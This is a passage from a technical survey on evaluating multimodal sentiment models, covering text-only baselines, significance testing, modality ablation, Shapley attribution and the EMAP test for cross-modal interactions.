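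| *Multi-Modal Sentiment Analysis with Dynamic Attention Fusion* | – | – | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* | – | 89.8% | – | 87.3% |

Wu and colleagues' multimodal model uses only text and audio. They left out video because it brought no benefit on CMU-MOSI and only a slight one on CH-SIMS.

The best text-only score on CMU-MOSI is 1.3 points below the best multimodal score. On CMU-MOSEI the gap is 1.7 points, but there only the multimodal model had access to earlier utterances. On CMU-MOSI, adding two earlier utterances improved the text-only model by 1.4 points, slightly more than adding audio did. A multimodal model that uses context should therefore be compared with a text-only model that also uses context.

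Wen and Tan's results show how hard it is to tune models equally. With every version trained for the same number of passes through the data, text alone reached 87.3%, text with video 88.1%, and all three 85.4%. They conclude that CMU-MOSI depends strongly on text and that the other channels can add noise. They may be right, but the full model averaged 89.1% under better settings, so the shared number of passes was probably too small for it. Equal tuning means searching equally hard for each model's best settings, which may include longer training.

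Their tables contain no text-only model with the better settings, so the real gain from audio and video is unknown and may be small, or absent on some metrics. The text-only model from the equal-budget comparison had a mean absolute error of 0.552 and a correlation of 0.883. The four tuned runs of the full model averaged 0.570 and 0.877, slightly worse on both, though their two-class accuracy was higher.

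Labels can also make a comparison unequal. Wu and colleagues report one of the larger benefits of audio on CH-SIMS, where simply joining text and audio features raised accuracy from 79.2% to 81.9% and correlation from 0.59 to 0.72. But that model's text and audio branches had also learned from the separate text and audio labels that CH-SIMS provides, while the text-only model had learned only from the overall label. When Wu and colleagues trained the joint model on the overall label only, accuracy was 78.3% and correlation 0.63. So most of the apparent benefit of audio came from the extra labels, or from combining them with audio.

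### Whether a one-point gain is real

The standard CMU-MOSI split has 1,284 training, 229 validation and 686 test clips. For a model with an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent clips, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{686}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points at 85% accuracy. A 95% confidence interval is then about 2.7 points either way. Many of the differences in the table above are smaller than this, and papers that leave out neutral clips have fewer than 686 to work with.

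Comparing two such intervals makes a real difference too hard to detect when both models are tested on the same clips, because clips that are easy for one tend to be easy for the other. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for accuracy, uses only the clips that exactly one model gets right. It counts those that the full model gets right ($b$) and those that the text model gets right ($c$). If the models were equally good, each of these clips would be equally likely to fall into either group.

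A one-point gain on 686 clips is a lead of seven clips, so $b - c = 7$. Whether that means anything depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Only the full model is right | Only the text model is right | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 37 | 30 | 0.46 |

In the first case, the full model corrects seven of the text model's errors and makes no new ones, which is unlikely to happen by chance. In the last case, the models differ on about 10% of the clips, and the lead could easily be chance. At that rate of disagreement, the full model would need a lead of about 18 clips, or 2.6 points, to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Readers can't work this out from two accuracies, so papers should publish the counts or the predictions for each clip.

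The calculation is still somewhat optimistic because it treats clips as independent. The 2,199 clips in CMU-MOSI come from 93 videos, so the test clips probably come from only around 30. If a model misreads one speaker's manner, it may get many of that speaker's clips wrong. Resampling whole videos instead of single clips accounts for this.

Random seeds are another source of uncertainty. Wen and Tan's four runs of the same full model ranged from 88.4% to 89.8% on CMU-MOSI, so a one-point gain could come from a lucky seed. Averaging over seeds addresses this, but the runs share one test set, so averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from which clips are in it. Lin and colleagues average over three seeds and report paired t-tests, but not standard deviations. If the pairs in such a test are seeds, a significant result means that one method reliably beats the other on those clips,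 but not necessarily on new speakers.

### Audio-only models may be using the words

An audio-only baseline may not isolate what the voice adds, because the recording also contains the words. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested whether a speech model uses those words. They trained wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, to predict arousal, valence and dominance on podcast recordings from MSP-PODCAST. They then transcribed the test recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice. The synthetic versions keep most of the words but lose the speaker's tone, so a model that uses only tone should fail on them.

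The metric was the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between predictions and true scores, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are their standard deviations and means. It equals 1 only if the predictions match the true scores exactly, and it falls if they are systematically too high or too narrowly spread.

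| Model | Test speech | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuned | Neutral synthetic | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Output layer only | Original | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.400 |
| Output layer only | Neutral synthetic | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The fine-tuned model lost nearly all its ability to predict arousal and dominance but kept about 60% of its valence score. Words and tone often carry the same information, so this figure isn't the share of valence performance that comes from words. It may also understate how much the model can get from words, because the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35% and the synthetic voice was unlike the training data.

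The dependence on words appeared only after Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned the network's main layers. When they trained just the output layer, valence performance was only slightly lower on the original speech but fell almost to zero on the synthetic speech. This second model may have performed badly because the voice was artificial, but its predictions also changed little when they changed the words in synthesised test sentences. Leaving the main layers fixed looks like an easy way to build an audio baseline that mostly reflects tone, at least for valence.

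The test sentences also revealed a shortcut in the fine-tuned model. It correctly gave higher valence to "excellent" than to "dreadful", but adding a negation lowered the average valence even of negative sentences. The drop was statistically significant only for neutral sentences. In the training data, utterances with more negations had slightly lower valence (correlation -0.14), and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues think the model learned this link. An audio-only model can thus learn accidental links between words and valence without receiving a transcript.

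High audio-only scores on sentiment are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues raised their audio-only score on CMU-MOSI from 46% to 71% by replacing hand-designed sound features with a network built for speech recognition. They noticed that sentiment accuracy was related to how well such networks recognise words, so part of the improvement may come from better recognition of what people said.

A text baseline's score also depends on where the transcript comes from. Combei compared an audio pipeline with one that automatically transcribed MELD's audio and then used only the text. The text pipeline reached a weighted F1 of 51.5%, against 49.3% for the audio pipeline. Manual transcripts raised the text score to 60.9%, so the source of the transcript mattered far more than the choice between text and audio. Badly cut clips may explain some of the gap between automatic and manual transcripts. Wang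 and Beigi found a clip whose MELD transcript is "Yeah!" but whose audio continues for another full sentence.

A manual transcript is the right input for measuring how much emotion or sentiment can be recognized from the words alone. But if the finished system will have only a recording, the text-only baseline should use automatic transcripts, as the system will, because a manual transcript relies on a human listener.

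### Use the same model with and without audio

Jing and Laban checked what happens to a study's conclusions when it runs the text-only condition on whichever large language model is convenient and the text-and-audio condition on an audio language model. They gave the same transcripts and prompts to gpt-5.2, which they used as a text-only model, and to gpt-audio-1.5, which also accepts sound.

The accuracy of gpt-5.2 and gpt-audio-1.5 was similar, at 83.2% and 81.8% on eNTERFACE'05 and within a point of each other on MELD and CMU-MOSEI. Jing and Laban also tested whether models make more errors when the words and the voice disagree. They scored the disagreement in each clip by the distance between the emotion in its words and the emotion in its voice, then estimated how the odds of an error change when that score rises by one standard deviation. An odds ratio above 1 means that errors become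 more likely as disagreement increases.

With text alone on eNTERFACE'05, the odds ratio relating disagreement to errors was 1.12 for gpt-5.2 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect. For gpt-audio-1.5 it was 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97), meaning fewer errors on clips with more disagreement. Neither model received the audio, so the difference can only come from how each processes the transcripts. The two models' estimates were similar on the other two datasets.

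The choice of text-only baseline matters because it is the reference point for the effect of adding sound. In Jing and Laban's main analysis, gpt-audio-1.5 had an odds ratio of 1.25 on eNTERFACE'05 when it received both text and audio. Compared with the 1.12 from gpt-5.2, this suggests that adding sound changes little, but compared with gpt-audio-1.5's own text-only result, it suggests that adding sound turns an advantage into a disadvantage. The two comparisons differ this much even though the accuracies were nearly identical. Since gpt-5.2 and gpt-audio-1.5 differ in more than their ability to process sound, only the comparison within one model can show the effect of audio.

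### Equal scores do not mean that the model ignores the voice and face

A full model that scores the same as a text-only model may still be using its other inputs, because they can introduce as many errors as they correct. Jing and Laban observed something like this in GLM-4-Voice, an audio language model. With one of their prompts on eNTERFACE'05, adding audio to the text changed 38% of the model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same (72.9% with text alone and 72.0% with both).

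The counts from the paired test can reveal such cases, since $b$ and $c$ can both be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Even two text-only models trained with different seeds will disagree on some clips, so the disagreement between two text-only runs is a useful reference. If the full model disagrees with a text-only run much more than that, audio or video is probably changing its answers.

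A higher score for the full model is also ambiguous, because an additive model can produce the same gain as one that uses the voice to interpret the words. A text-only baseline is trained separately, so it measures what text alone can achieve, which may differ from how the full model uses text. For example, the full model might rely on the transcript for a clip that it could have classified from the face. Detecting this requires changing the full model's inputs.

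## Removing or corrupting one modality in a trained model

One can test whether a trained model uses the voice by changing the voice, keeping the model's weights fixed, and seeing whether the output changes.

### Zeroing, noise and exchange

Suppose an encoder has turned the transcript of clip $i$ into a vector $u_i$, which the rest of the network combines with the vectors for audio and video. A researcher can intervene at this point in three ways:

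- Zeroing replaces $u_i$ with a vector of zeros.
- Adding noise replaces it with $u_i + \varepsilon$, where each number in $\varepsilon$ is a random draw, for example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Exchange replaces it with $u_j$, the vector of another test clip $j$ chosen at random.

The researcher removes or corrupts the text vector of clip $i$, leaves the audio and video vectors unchanged, and compares the network's new prediction with the clip's true label. The same steps work for removing or corrupting audio or video instead.

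Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned the exchange test into a standard measure. They repeat the exchange five times for each clip, average the accuracy, and subtract it from the accuracy with the original inputs:

$$P(m) = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{Acc}_{m\text{ exchanged}}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is either the model's own accuracy, for comparing models on one task, or the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, for comparing tasks.

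One of their examples is SocialIQ, a dataset in which a model is given a video, a question about the people in it and a proposed answer, and must decide whether the answer is correct. Their best model was right 67.4% of the time with all inputs intact. Swapping the video lowered its accuracy to 64.4%, while swapping the proposed answer lowered it to 57.1%, the same as always giving the most common label. This second drop, of 10.3 points, is 15% of the model's original accuracy, or 24% of the difference between a perfect score and the score from always giving the most common label.

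The result made Gat and colleagues suspicious, so they trained a model on the proposed answers alone. It reached 68.7%, more than the model given all the inputs. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier then got 66.7% with no training on SocialIQ, because correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative. The exchange test had pointed to the right input, but they needed these further experiments to find the shortcut.

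Researchers can also damage the recording itself before the normal feature extraction. *Robust-MSA* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this at chosen words in a clip. It can blank or blur the picture, mute the sound or add background noise, and delete or replace the words. In the paper's demonstration, blanking the picture removed the measurements of the speaker's wink and changed the prediction from positive to neutral. One clip can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how an average effect close to zero can include clips where the face mattered.

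### Five networks without their text

In the founding study of this kind for sentiment, Hazarika and colleagues tested five networks (MISA, BBFN, Self-MM, MMIM and MulT) on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. BBFN is designed to give text a central role, whereas MulT connects each pair of modalities in both directions.

MISA's performance on CMU-MOSI dropped sharply without text but not significantly without audio or video. Yang and Ogata's audio-only and video-only models did poorly on the same dataset, so even a network that made good use of audio and video would have scored badly without text.

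Text rarely disappears from every clip in practice, so Hazarika and colleagues also tested all five networks with the text zeroed, or with noise added to it, in a random 30% of test clips. On CMU-MOSI, the scores fell by these amounts:

| Network | F1, text zeroed | F1, noise added | Correlation, text zeroed | Correlation, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 11.53 | 9.96 | 0.122 | 0.210 |
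| BBFN | 10.55 | 8.58 | 0.127 | 0.232 |
| Self-MM | 11.74 | 8.35 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| MMIM | 9.37 | 9.55 | 0.117 | 0.197 |
| MulT | 12.17 | 8.99 | 0.113 | 0.295 |

On CMU-MOSEI, zeroing text in 30% of clips lowered F1 by 6.6 to 10.6 points.

A loss of ten points is about as bad as it could be when only 30% of the clips are damaged. If a model is right on 82% of clips and has to guess on 30% of them, with a 50% chance each time, its accuracy falls by $0.3 \times (82 - 50) = 9.6$ points. The networks were therefore roughly guessing on the damaged clips. Readers of such tests should divide the drop by the share of clips that the researchers damaged, which gives the loss on those clips alone.

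Noise usually lowered F1 less than zeroing did, but it always lowered correlation more. This is probably because zeroing gives every affected clip the same text vector, so the predictions bunch together, while noise scatters them and produces some extreme scores. The amount of noise is arbitrary. A standard deviation of 1 may overwhelm one network's text vectors and barely disturb another's, so the noise columns are a poor basis for ranking the networks.

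### Newer models

Newer results are mostly consistent with this. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four datasets, training each model once, then testing the same weights with different inputs missing. Text was the dominant modality throughout, and the results suggest that larger language models may make the imbalance worse.

*MVFA* (2026) attaches audio and video to the language model ChatGLM3-6B. Its accuracy on MELD is 67.4% with all inputs, 66.6% without audio and 47.2% without text. Always answering "neutral" would get 48% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 31%, so without text *MVFA* is slightly worse than this baseline on accuracy and only a little better on weighted F1, at 35.4%. Wang and Beigi's separately trained audio and video model reached a weighted F1 of 48.2% on a cleaned version of MELD, so the voice and face probably contain more useful information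 than *MVFA* extracts.

Papers often present a small drop in score after a modality is removed as evidence of robustness. *AffectVerse* (2026) does this when its score on MELD falls from 58.47% to 58.32% without video. A model that had never learned to use the video would produce the same result. *AffectVerse* tests the removal of audio or video but never text, and removing text would show whether the model can work from the voice and face.

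Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, tested a model trained with stretches of text, audio and video hidden, and occasionally a whole modality. The model classifies clips from a subset of CMU-MOSEI as negative, neutral or positive. Its macro F1 was 0.655 with complete inputs, 0.454 without text and 0.148 with no input. Unlike the networks from 2022, it made substantial use of the voice and face when text was missing. Text still mattered far more than audio or video. Hiding a stretch of text raised the mean absolute error on validation clips by 0.017 to 0.029, depending on where the gap fell, compared with at most 0.002 for audio or video.

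Reliance on text also depends on the task, and multimodal networks do not show it on every dataset. On the sarcasm dataset MUStARD, *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports 83.3% accuracy with all three modalities, 82.6% with audio and video, and 79.6% with text and either audio or video. Accuracy varies by four or five points between runs, which is too much to tell which modality matters most, but there is no sign of the sharp drop that MISA showed without text on CMU-MOSI.

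### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

When modalities are removed one at a time, the resulting drops in accuracy may not sum to the model's gain over chance. Gat and colleagues built artificial data in which the label depends on whether two hidden numbers, one in each modality, have the same sign. A network classified every example correctly, but swapping either modality between examples reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Each modality therefore scored 50 points, for a total of 100, although the model was only 50 points better than chance. The opposite happens when two modalities contain the same information. Removing either one doesn't lower accuracy, so both score zero.

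The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the modalities could arrive. Let $V(S)$ be the model's accuracy with the set of modalities $S$, and let $n$ be the number of modalities. The value of modality $m$ is

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \not\ni m} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{m\}) - V(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets that leave out $m$. With three modalities, the gain from adding $m$ to nothing has a weight of 1/3, the gain from adding it to each single modality has a weight of 1/6, and the gain from adding it to the other two together has a weight of 1/3.

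Take an invented model with these accuracies:

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Text | 80 |
| Audio | 58 |
| Video | 56 |
| Text and audio | 81 |
| Text and video | 81 |
| Audio and video | 60 |
| All three | 82 |

Text adds 30 points to nothing, 23 to audio, 25 to video and 22 to audio and video together. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{3}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(23 + 25) + \tfrac{1}{3}(22) \approx 25.3$$

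The same calculation for the other two gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 + 4) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) \approx 3.8$$

$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{3}(6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 + 2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) \approx 2.8$$

The three values sum to 32, the full gain from 50 to 82. Removing one modality at a time from the complete model would have given 22, 1 and 1, leaving 8 points not attributed to any modality.

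*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) lists four properties that make this division attractive. The values sum to the total gain. Two modalities that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit. A modality that adds the same amount to every combination as it contributes alone is credited with that amount. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each modality's value is the sum of its values under those two. No other rule satisfies all four.

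That guarantee covers the arithmetic but leaves two choices to the researcher. The first is what accuracy to assign to the model when it has no input. A network given all zeros produces the same answer for every clip, and that answer can depend on how training happened to start. Hu and colleagues therefore use the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. This choice matters a lot for weak modalities. If the most common answer in the invented example were right 60% of the time instead of 50%, each value would fall by a third of the ten-point difference, to 22.0 for text, 0.5 for audio and -0.5 for video. Video's value would change from slightly positive to slightly negative, even though the model was the same.

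The other choice is whether to average at all. Most of the 3.8 points for audio come from the 8 points it adds when there is no text or video. The 8-point figure is more relevant to a system whose transcripts sometimes fail, while the 1 point that audio adds to text and video is more relevant to a system that will always have both. Publishing all eight accuracies lets readers work out either figure.

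Hu and colleagues computed Shapley values for text and audio on CMU-MOSEI. Their early-fusion network was 80.2% accurate, compared with 71.0% for always answering "positive". Text received practically all of the 9.2-point gain and audio almost none. The three other fusion methods gave nearly the same split. They used older features for both text and audio, and the audio-only model did no better than the constant answer, so the audio features may have carried little useful information. Sun and colleagues apply the same formula to omni-modal models on clips whose modalities conflict.

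### When the size of a drop misleads

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the drop in accuracy depended on how the text was removed. Zeroing the text lowered the same early-fusion network's accuracy to 71.0%, the level of the constant answer. Swapping in the text of a random clip lowered it to about 63%, because the new text expressed its own sentiment and the network's predictions followed it. Accuracy hardly changed when the new text came from a clip with the same label, but the network lost about 60% of its accuracy when the labels differed. The drop after a swap therefore combines the loss of the right words with the effect of wrong ones, and it can be larger than the benefit of having the modality.

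Zeroing has a different problem, which is that a network always trained with a transcript has never received a text vector of zeros, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the lack of evidence. Noise has the same problem, as results for BBFN show. When BBFN was trained with some noisy text, noise lowered its F1 on CMU-MOSI by 0.16 points instead of 8.58, but missing text still lowered it by 7.28 points. Unfamiliar input therefore explains most of BBFN's original sensitivity to noise but not most of its sensitivity to missing text.

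Zeros may also be more common in some modalities than in others during training. Mao and colleagues point out that video features drop to zero when software fails to detect a face, which happens in ordinary recordings. A network may therefore have learned to handle missing faces but never have encountered an empty transcript, which would exaggerate the difference between removing text and removing video. Many systems also rescale each feature to have a mean of zero, and Kong and colleagues note that a missing face is then represented as an average one.

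Partial removal can err in the other direction. BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so hiding "terrible" after encoding leaves traces of it in the vectors of the neighbouring words. Kong and colleagues compared this usual method with deleting the words before encoding. In a test that hid 40% of one or more modalities, macro F1 on validation clips was 0.639 with the usual method and 0.607 with deletion before encoding.

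A small drop is also hard to interpret, because a model may use the voice for information that the words also supply. Kong and colleagues' model probably does this. Without text, it still did far better than a constant answer, so its audio and video inputs carry information about sentiment. Yet a version trained on text alone had nearly the same average error over their missing-input tests (0.601 against 0.597), within the usual variation between training runs. One way to find such overlap is to remove audio and video together, then repeat the test with the text already gone.

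Attention weights are available without extra runs, but they don't reliably show how much a modality influences the answer. They measure how strongly a network mixes one part of the input into its calculation at a given layer. That part may contain nothing relevant, or later layers may discard it. Video also comes in many more pieces than text or audio, and Sun and colleagues found that it could receive a sizeable share of the total attention while having little influence on the answer. Kong and colleagues reject attention weights as explanations for similar reasons, and instead rerun the whole model with inputs removed.

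### Choosing a test

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Checking quickly during development for dependence on one modality | Zeroing, applied to every test clip |
| Finding out whether a finished model responds to the voice or face | Exchange, with several random draws per clip |
| Predicting what happens when a camera, microphone or transcriber fails | Damaging the raw recording or transcript in the way the failure would |
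| Dividing a model's accuracy between its inputs | Shapley values, with the accuracy for every combination |
| Measuring how much the voice and face could contribute | Training new models without text |

In the exchange test, it helps to count how many answers change as well as measure how far accuracy falls. Drawing replacements from the same speaker avoids pairing a face with someone else's voice, a combination that would never appear in the training data.

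Removing a modality is easier with large language models that accept several, because a user can leave an input out of the prompt and many of these models were trained partly on text or speech alone. Testing whether an audio language model uses tone, however, requires keeping the words and changing how the speaker says them, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did with their neutral synthetic voice.

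## Testing whether a model combines modalities or only adds them up

A model can respond to the voice in every clip without using it to interpret the words. Suppose an additive model gives 3 points to "great", -3 to "awful" and 0 to "okay", then adds 1 for a warm voice or subtracts 1 for a flat one. Removing the voice lowers the model's accuracy, because the voice determines whether "okay" scores as positive or negative. Exchange tests and Shapley values would also detect the voice's effect. But a flat voice always gives a score two points lower than a warm one, whichever word is spoken.

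This is what defines an additive model. The effect of replacing voice $a$ with voice $a'$ is the same for any two texts $t$ and $t'$:

$$f(t,a) - f(t,a') = f(t',a) - f(t',a')$$

A model has cross-modal interactions to the extent that it departs from this equality.

Researchers often look for interactions between modalities by training an additive model and a more flexible one, then attributing any gain in accuracy to interactions. However, the flexible model may just process the words better, or its designers may have tuned it more carefully. A cleaner test is to remove the interactions from a single trained model and leave everything else unchanged.

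### The closest additive version of a model

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) proposed such a test, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). With text and voice, it works as follows for $N$ test clips:

1. Run the model on every text with every clip's voice, including mismatched pairs. This gives an $N \times N$ table of scores.
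2. Average each row, to get the model's typical score for a text across all voices.
3. Average each column, to get its typical score for a voice across all texts.
4. For each real clip, add its row mean and its column mean, then subtract the mean of the whole table.
5. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with the accuracy of the original ones.

As a formula, the new score for clip $i$ is

$$\hat{f}(t_i,a_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,a_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,a_k)$$

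The subtraction is necessary because the row mean and the column mean both include the model's overall level. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the overall mean, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it.)

Here is a small example with two texts and two voices, where a score above zero means a positive prediction:

| Original scores | Warm voice | Flat voice | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
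| "great" | 6 | -1 | 2.5 |
| "awful" | -4 | -4 | -4 |
| Column mean | 1 | -2.5 | -0.75 |

For "great" in a flat voice, the new score is $2.5 + (-2.5) - (-0.75) = 0.75$. The same calculation for all four cells gives:

| Projected scores | Warm voice | Flat voice |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| "awful" | -2.25 | -5.75 |

In the original model, a flat voice lowers the score for "great" by 7 points and leaves the score for "awful" unchanged. In the projection, it lowers both scores by 3.5 points. As a result, the prediction for "great" in a flat voice changes from negative to positive, which is wrong if the speaker was being sarcastic.

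Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive set of scores is as close to the original table by squared error. The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

The table contains every combination, but only the real clips count towards accuracy. Suppose the two real clips were "great" in a warm voice and "awful" in a flat one. Their projected scores, 4.25 and -5.75, have the right signs, so accuracy wouldn't fall, even though the model contains a large interaction. If the real clips were "great" in a flat voice and "awful" in a warm one, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. EMAP can therefore miss interactions on a test set where words and voice mostly agree, so it makes sense to report the change in accuracy separately for clips where they conflict.

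### Results on images and text

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on tasks that require interactions between image and text. In VQA 2.0, a model answers questions about images, and the dataset's creators paired the same question with different images so that a model couldn't infer the answer from the question alone. LXMERT, a pretrained network for images and text, answered 70.3% of the questions correctly, and its EMAP projection answered 40.5% correctly. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%. On GQA, a similar dataset, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. The projections' accuracy was close to that of text-only models on these datasets.

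They then applied EMAP to seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way. Two involve the sentiment of tweets with images:

| Task | Measure | Text only | Linear additive model | Best flexible model | EMAP of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Twitter set (about 4,000 tweets) | Accuracy | 73.1 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Smaller Twitter set (603 tweets) | AUC | 69.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |

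AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive tweet above a random negative one, as a percentage, so guessing gives 50.

On the larger set, the flexible model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but it lost only 0.2 points when interactions between text and image were removed. Nearly all of its advantage must have come from better use of the text and the image separately. Comparing the two models alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the flexible one combined text and image. The model and its projection, the version without interactions, gave the same answer for 96.7% of tweets, about as often as two copies of the model trained with different random seeds (97.9%).

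Only one of the seven tasks, identifying how a tweet's text and image relate, showed a noticeable loss. Its F1 score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

The larger Twitter set has separate sentiment labels for text and image, and Hessel and Lee followed earlier work in removing tweets where one was positive and the other negative. Interactions were most likely to matter in those tweets. The result shows that the model didn't need interactions for the remaining tweets, but it is little evidence about how the model handles irony or mixed messages. The smaller set has too few tweets to show much either way.

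### What model comparisons suggest for video sentiment

These are image-and-text tasks, and the models date from 2020, so the results may not hold for speech and video. On CMU-MOSEI, comparisons between additive and more flexible models have had mixed results. Liang and colleagues estimated the redundancy and synergy in the dataset and trained several networks on its text and audio. Averaging the outputs of separate text and audio networks gave 80% accuracy. Tensor fusion, which multiplies the two representations, also gave 80%, and another multiplicative method gave 81%.

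A related paper found larger differences. Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, report the best accuracy for three groups of models:

| Dataset | Single modality | Simple fusion, such as averaging or voting | Complex fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| CMU-MOSEI | 82% | 85% | 88% |

Complex fusion beats simple fusion by two or three points. On the larger Twitter set, the flexible model beat its additive competitor by more than that, yet almost none of its lead came from interactions. To credit complex fusion's lead to interactions, one would need to project the complex models themselves onto additive ones and measure how much accuracy they lose.

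### Running the test on speech and video

EMAP needs $N^2$ scores for $N$ test items, which is 470,596 for the 686 test clips of CMU-MOSI and 6.8 million for MELD's 2,610 test utterances. This is manageable for a network with separate encoders, because each encoder processes each clip once and only the small fusion network runs on every pair. An omni-modal model that processes all its inputs together may need a full run for every pair. Hessel and Lee suggest repeating the test on random samples of 500 items, which takes 250,000 scores per sample.

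They note that the method extends to more than two modalities. The same averaging gives, for text, audio and video,

$$\hat{f}(t_i,a_i,v_i) = \bar{f}(t_i) + \bar{f}(a_i) + \bar{f}(v_i) - 2\mu$$

where $\bar{f}(t_i)$ is the average score for text $i$ over all combinations of voices and faces, the other two terms are the equivalent averages for audio and video, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. Scoring every combination would take $N^3$ runs, or about 323 million for CMU-MOSI, so in practice one would estimate the averages from random combinations.

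We can reduce the number of runs to $N^2$ by keeping each clip's voice and face together and exchanging only the text. This tests whether the effect of the words depends on how the speaker delivers them. It doesn't detect interactions between the voice and the face, because the projection preserves them.

The scores should be the model's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, because the conversion can make an additive model look as if it combines modalities. Suppose an additive model gives 3 points to positive words and 0 to neutral ones, adds 1 for a warm voice or subtracts 1 for a flat one, and then applies the logistic function. Replacing the flat voice with the warm one raises the probability of a positive label from 0.88 to 0.98 for positive words, but from 0.27 to 0.73 for neutral ones. The voice appears to matter more for neutral words, even though it changes the raw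 score by 2 points in both cases.

Limiting the output range has the same effect. An additive model with scores of 6, -1, -4 and -11 would produce the original table in the "great" and "awful" example if its designers replaced every score below -4 with -4. For a language model that writes out its answer, one can use the log-probabilities of the possible labels instead.

Speech also creates a problem that images don't, because a recording contains the speaker's words. Pairing the transcript "great" with another clip's audio may give the model two different sentences. A non-additive change in its score may then come from the clash between those sentences rather than from the tone of voice. Models that align audio with each word have a further problem, since a five-word transcript doesn't fit a twenty-word recording. EMAP is easier to interpret when text is paired with silent video, or with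 audio features that carry little information about the words.

Researchers can also use the projection to find clips to examine. If the original model and its projection label a clip differently, interactions between modalities changed the answer. Watching those clips may show whether the model used the voice sensibly or just reacted to an odd recording.

### Why an additive model doesn't mean an additive task

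If EMAP leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, the interactions in that model didn't help on that test set. A better model might still benefit from them. Hessel and Lee suggest that their models may not have benefited because networks need a lot of data to learn interactions, or because the models' encoders for single modalities were too weak. For example, a model can't learn that a flat voice reverses the meaning of "great" if its audio features don't distinguish a flat voice from a warm one. Weak encoders may be a problem in older sentiment systems, since Yang and Ogata's audio-only models were barely better than chance on CMU-MOSI.

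Conversely, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the task needs interactions. In the "great" and "awful" example, the projection gets sarcastic praise wrong, but another additive model gets all four cases right if it gives 2 points to "great", -4 to "awful", 0 to a warm voice and -3 to a flat one. The four scores are then 2, -1, -4 and -7, with the same signs as the original model's. EMAP finds the additive model closest to the original scores, which may not be the one that best predicts the labels.

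This is why Hessel and Lee recommend training the strongest possible additive model, in addition to training single-modality baselines and computing the EMAP of the best flexible model. If the additive model is as accurate as the flexible one, that accuracy doesn't require interactions between modalities, even if the flexible model uses them.

Hessel and Lee examined how well additive models can reproduce rules that turn yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer. With one feature per modality, there are 16 possible rules, and additive models can reproduce 14 of them once a cut-off turns the sum into an answer. The two exceptions depend on whether the features match, as when a flat voice makes "great" negative and "awful" positive. With three features per modality, they sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly. Real emotional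 cues don't follow random rules, but the result shows that additive models soon become inadequate when several cues change each other's meaning.

### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

While EMAP examines a trained model, partial information decomposition, the method behind the synergy estimates for MOSEI and MUStARD, tries to measure how much combining modalities can help on a given dataset. It starts from mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $X$. This is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

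For text $T$, video $V$ and the label $Y$, the decomposition consists of redundancy $R$, the information unique to text ($U_T$) and to video ($U_V$), and synergy $S$:

$$I(T;Y) = R + U_T$$

$$I(V;Y) = R + U_V$$

$$I(T,V;Y) = R + U_T + U_V + S$$

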